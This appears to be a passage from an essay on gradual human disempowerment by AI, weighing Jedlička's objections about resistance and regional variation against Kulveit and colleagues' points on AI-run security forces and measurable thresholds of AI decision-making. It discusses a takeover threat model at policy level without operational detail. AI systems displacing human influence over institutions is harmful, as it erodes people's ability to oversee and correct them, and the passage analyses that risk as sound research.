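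Jedlička objects that such scenarios include only feedback loops that make matters worse, although people often push back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have gone on strike for protection against AI. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI in different ways, which would make a uniform global loss of control less likely. But he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues add that governments with AI-run security forces might stop protests before they grew. Resistance also requires people to notice that something is wrong, so we can rely on it less the more accurately Gradualism describes how the transition feels.

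People can decide how to respond to gradual change without waiting for a decisive moment. Countries set a voting age, for example, even though no one suddenly becomes wise enough to vote on a particular birthday. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and they ask researchers to look for thresholds beyond which human influence is in danger. A legislature could commit now to a public review if that share reached, say, 25 percent. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but arbitrary cutoffs can still prompt people to act. Enforcing a limit would be harder than choosing one, because companies have more reason to get around it the more money it costs them.

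### Why significance is not a forecast

The significance objection does not support any forecast of superintelligence. The users who mourned GPT-4o lost something that mattered to them whether or not machines ever surpass people at everything. Many others could have similar experiences even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. A forecast also could not settle what the change means. Even if someone proved that superhuman machines would arrive in 2031, a translator would still have to work out whether her profession had been worth devoting her life to.

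Jedlička argues that people's expectations can change the course of AI, but this does not provide a forecast either. He allows that people who expect the Singularity may speed it up instead of stopping it, and that protests may fail and leave the companies stronger. A forecaster who knew that millions of people consider AI momentous would have a reason to watch strikes, elections and investment, but she would not know whether these will speed AI up or slow it down.
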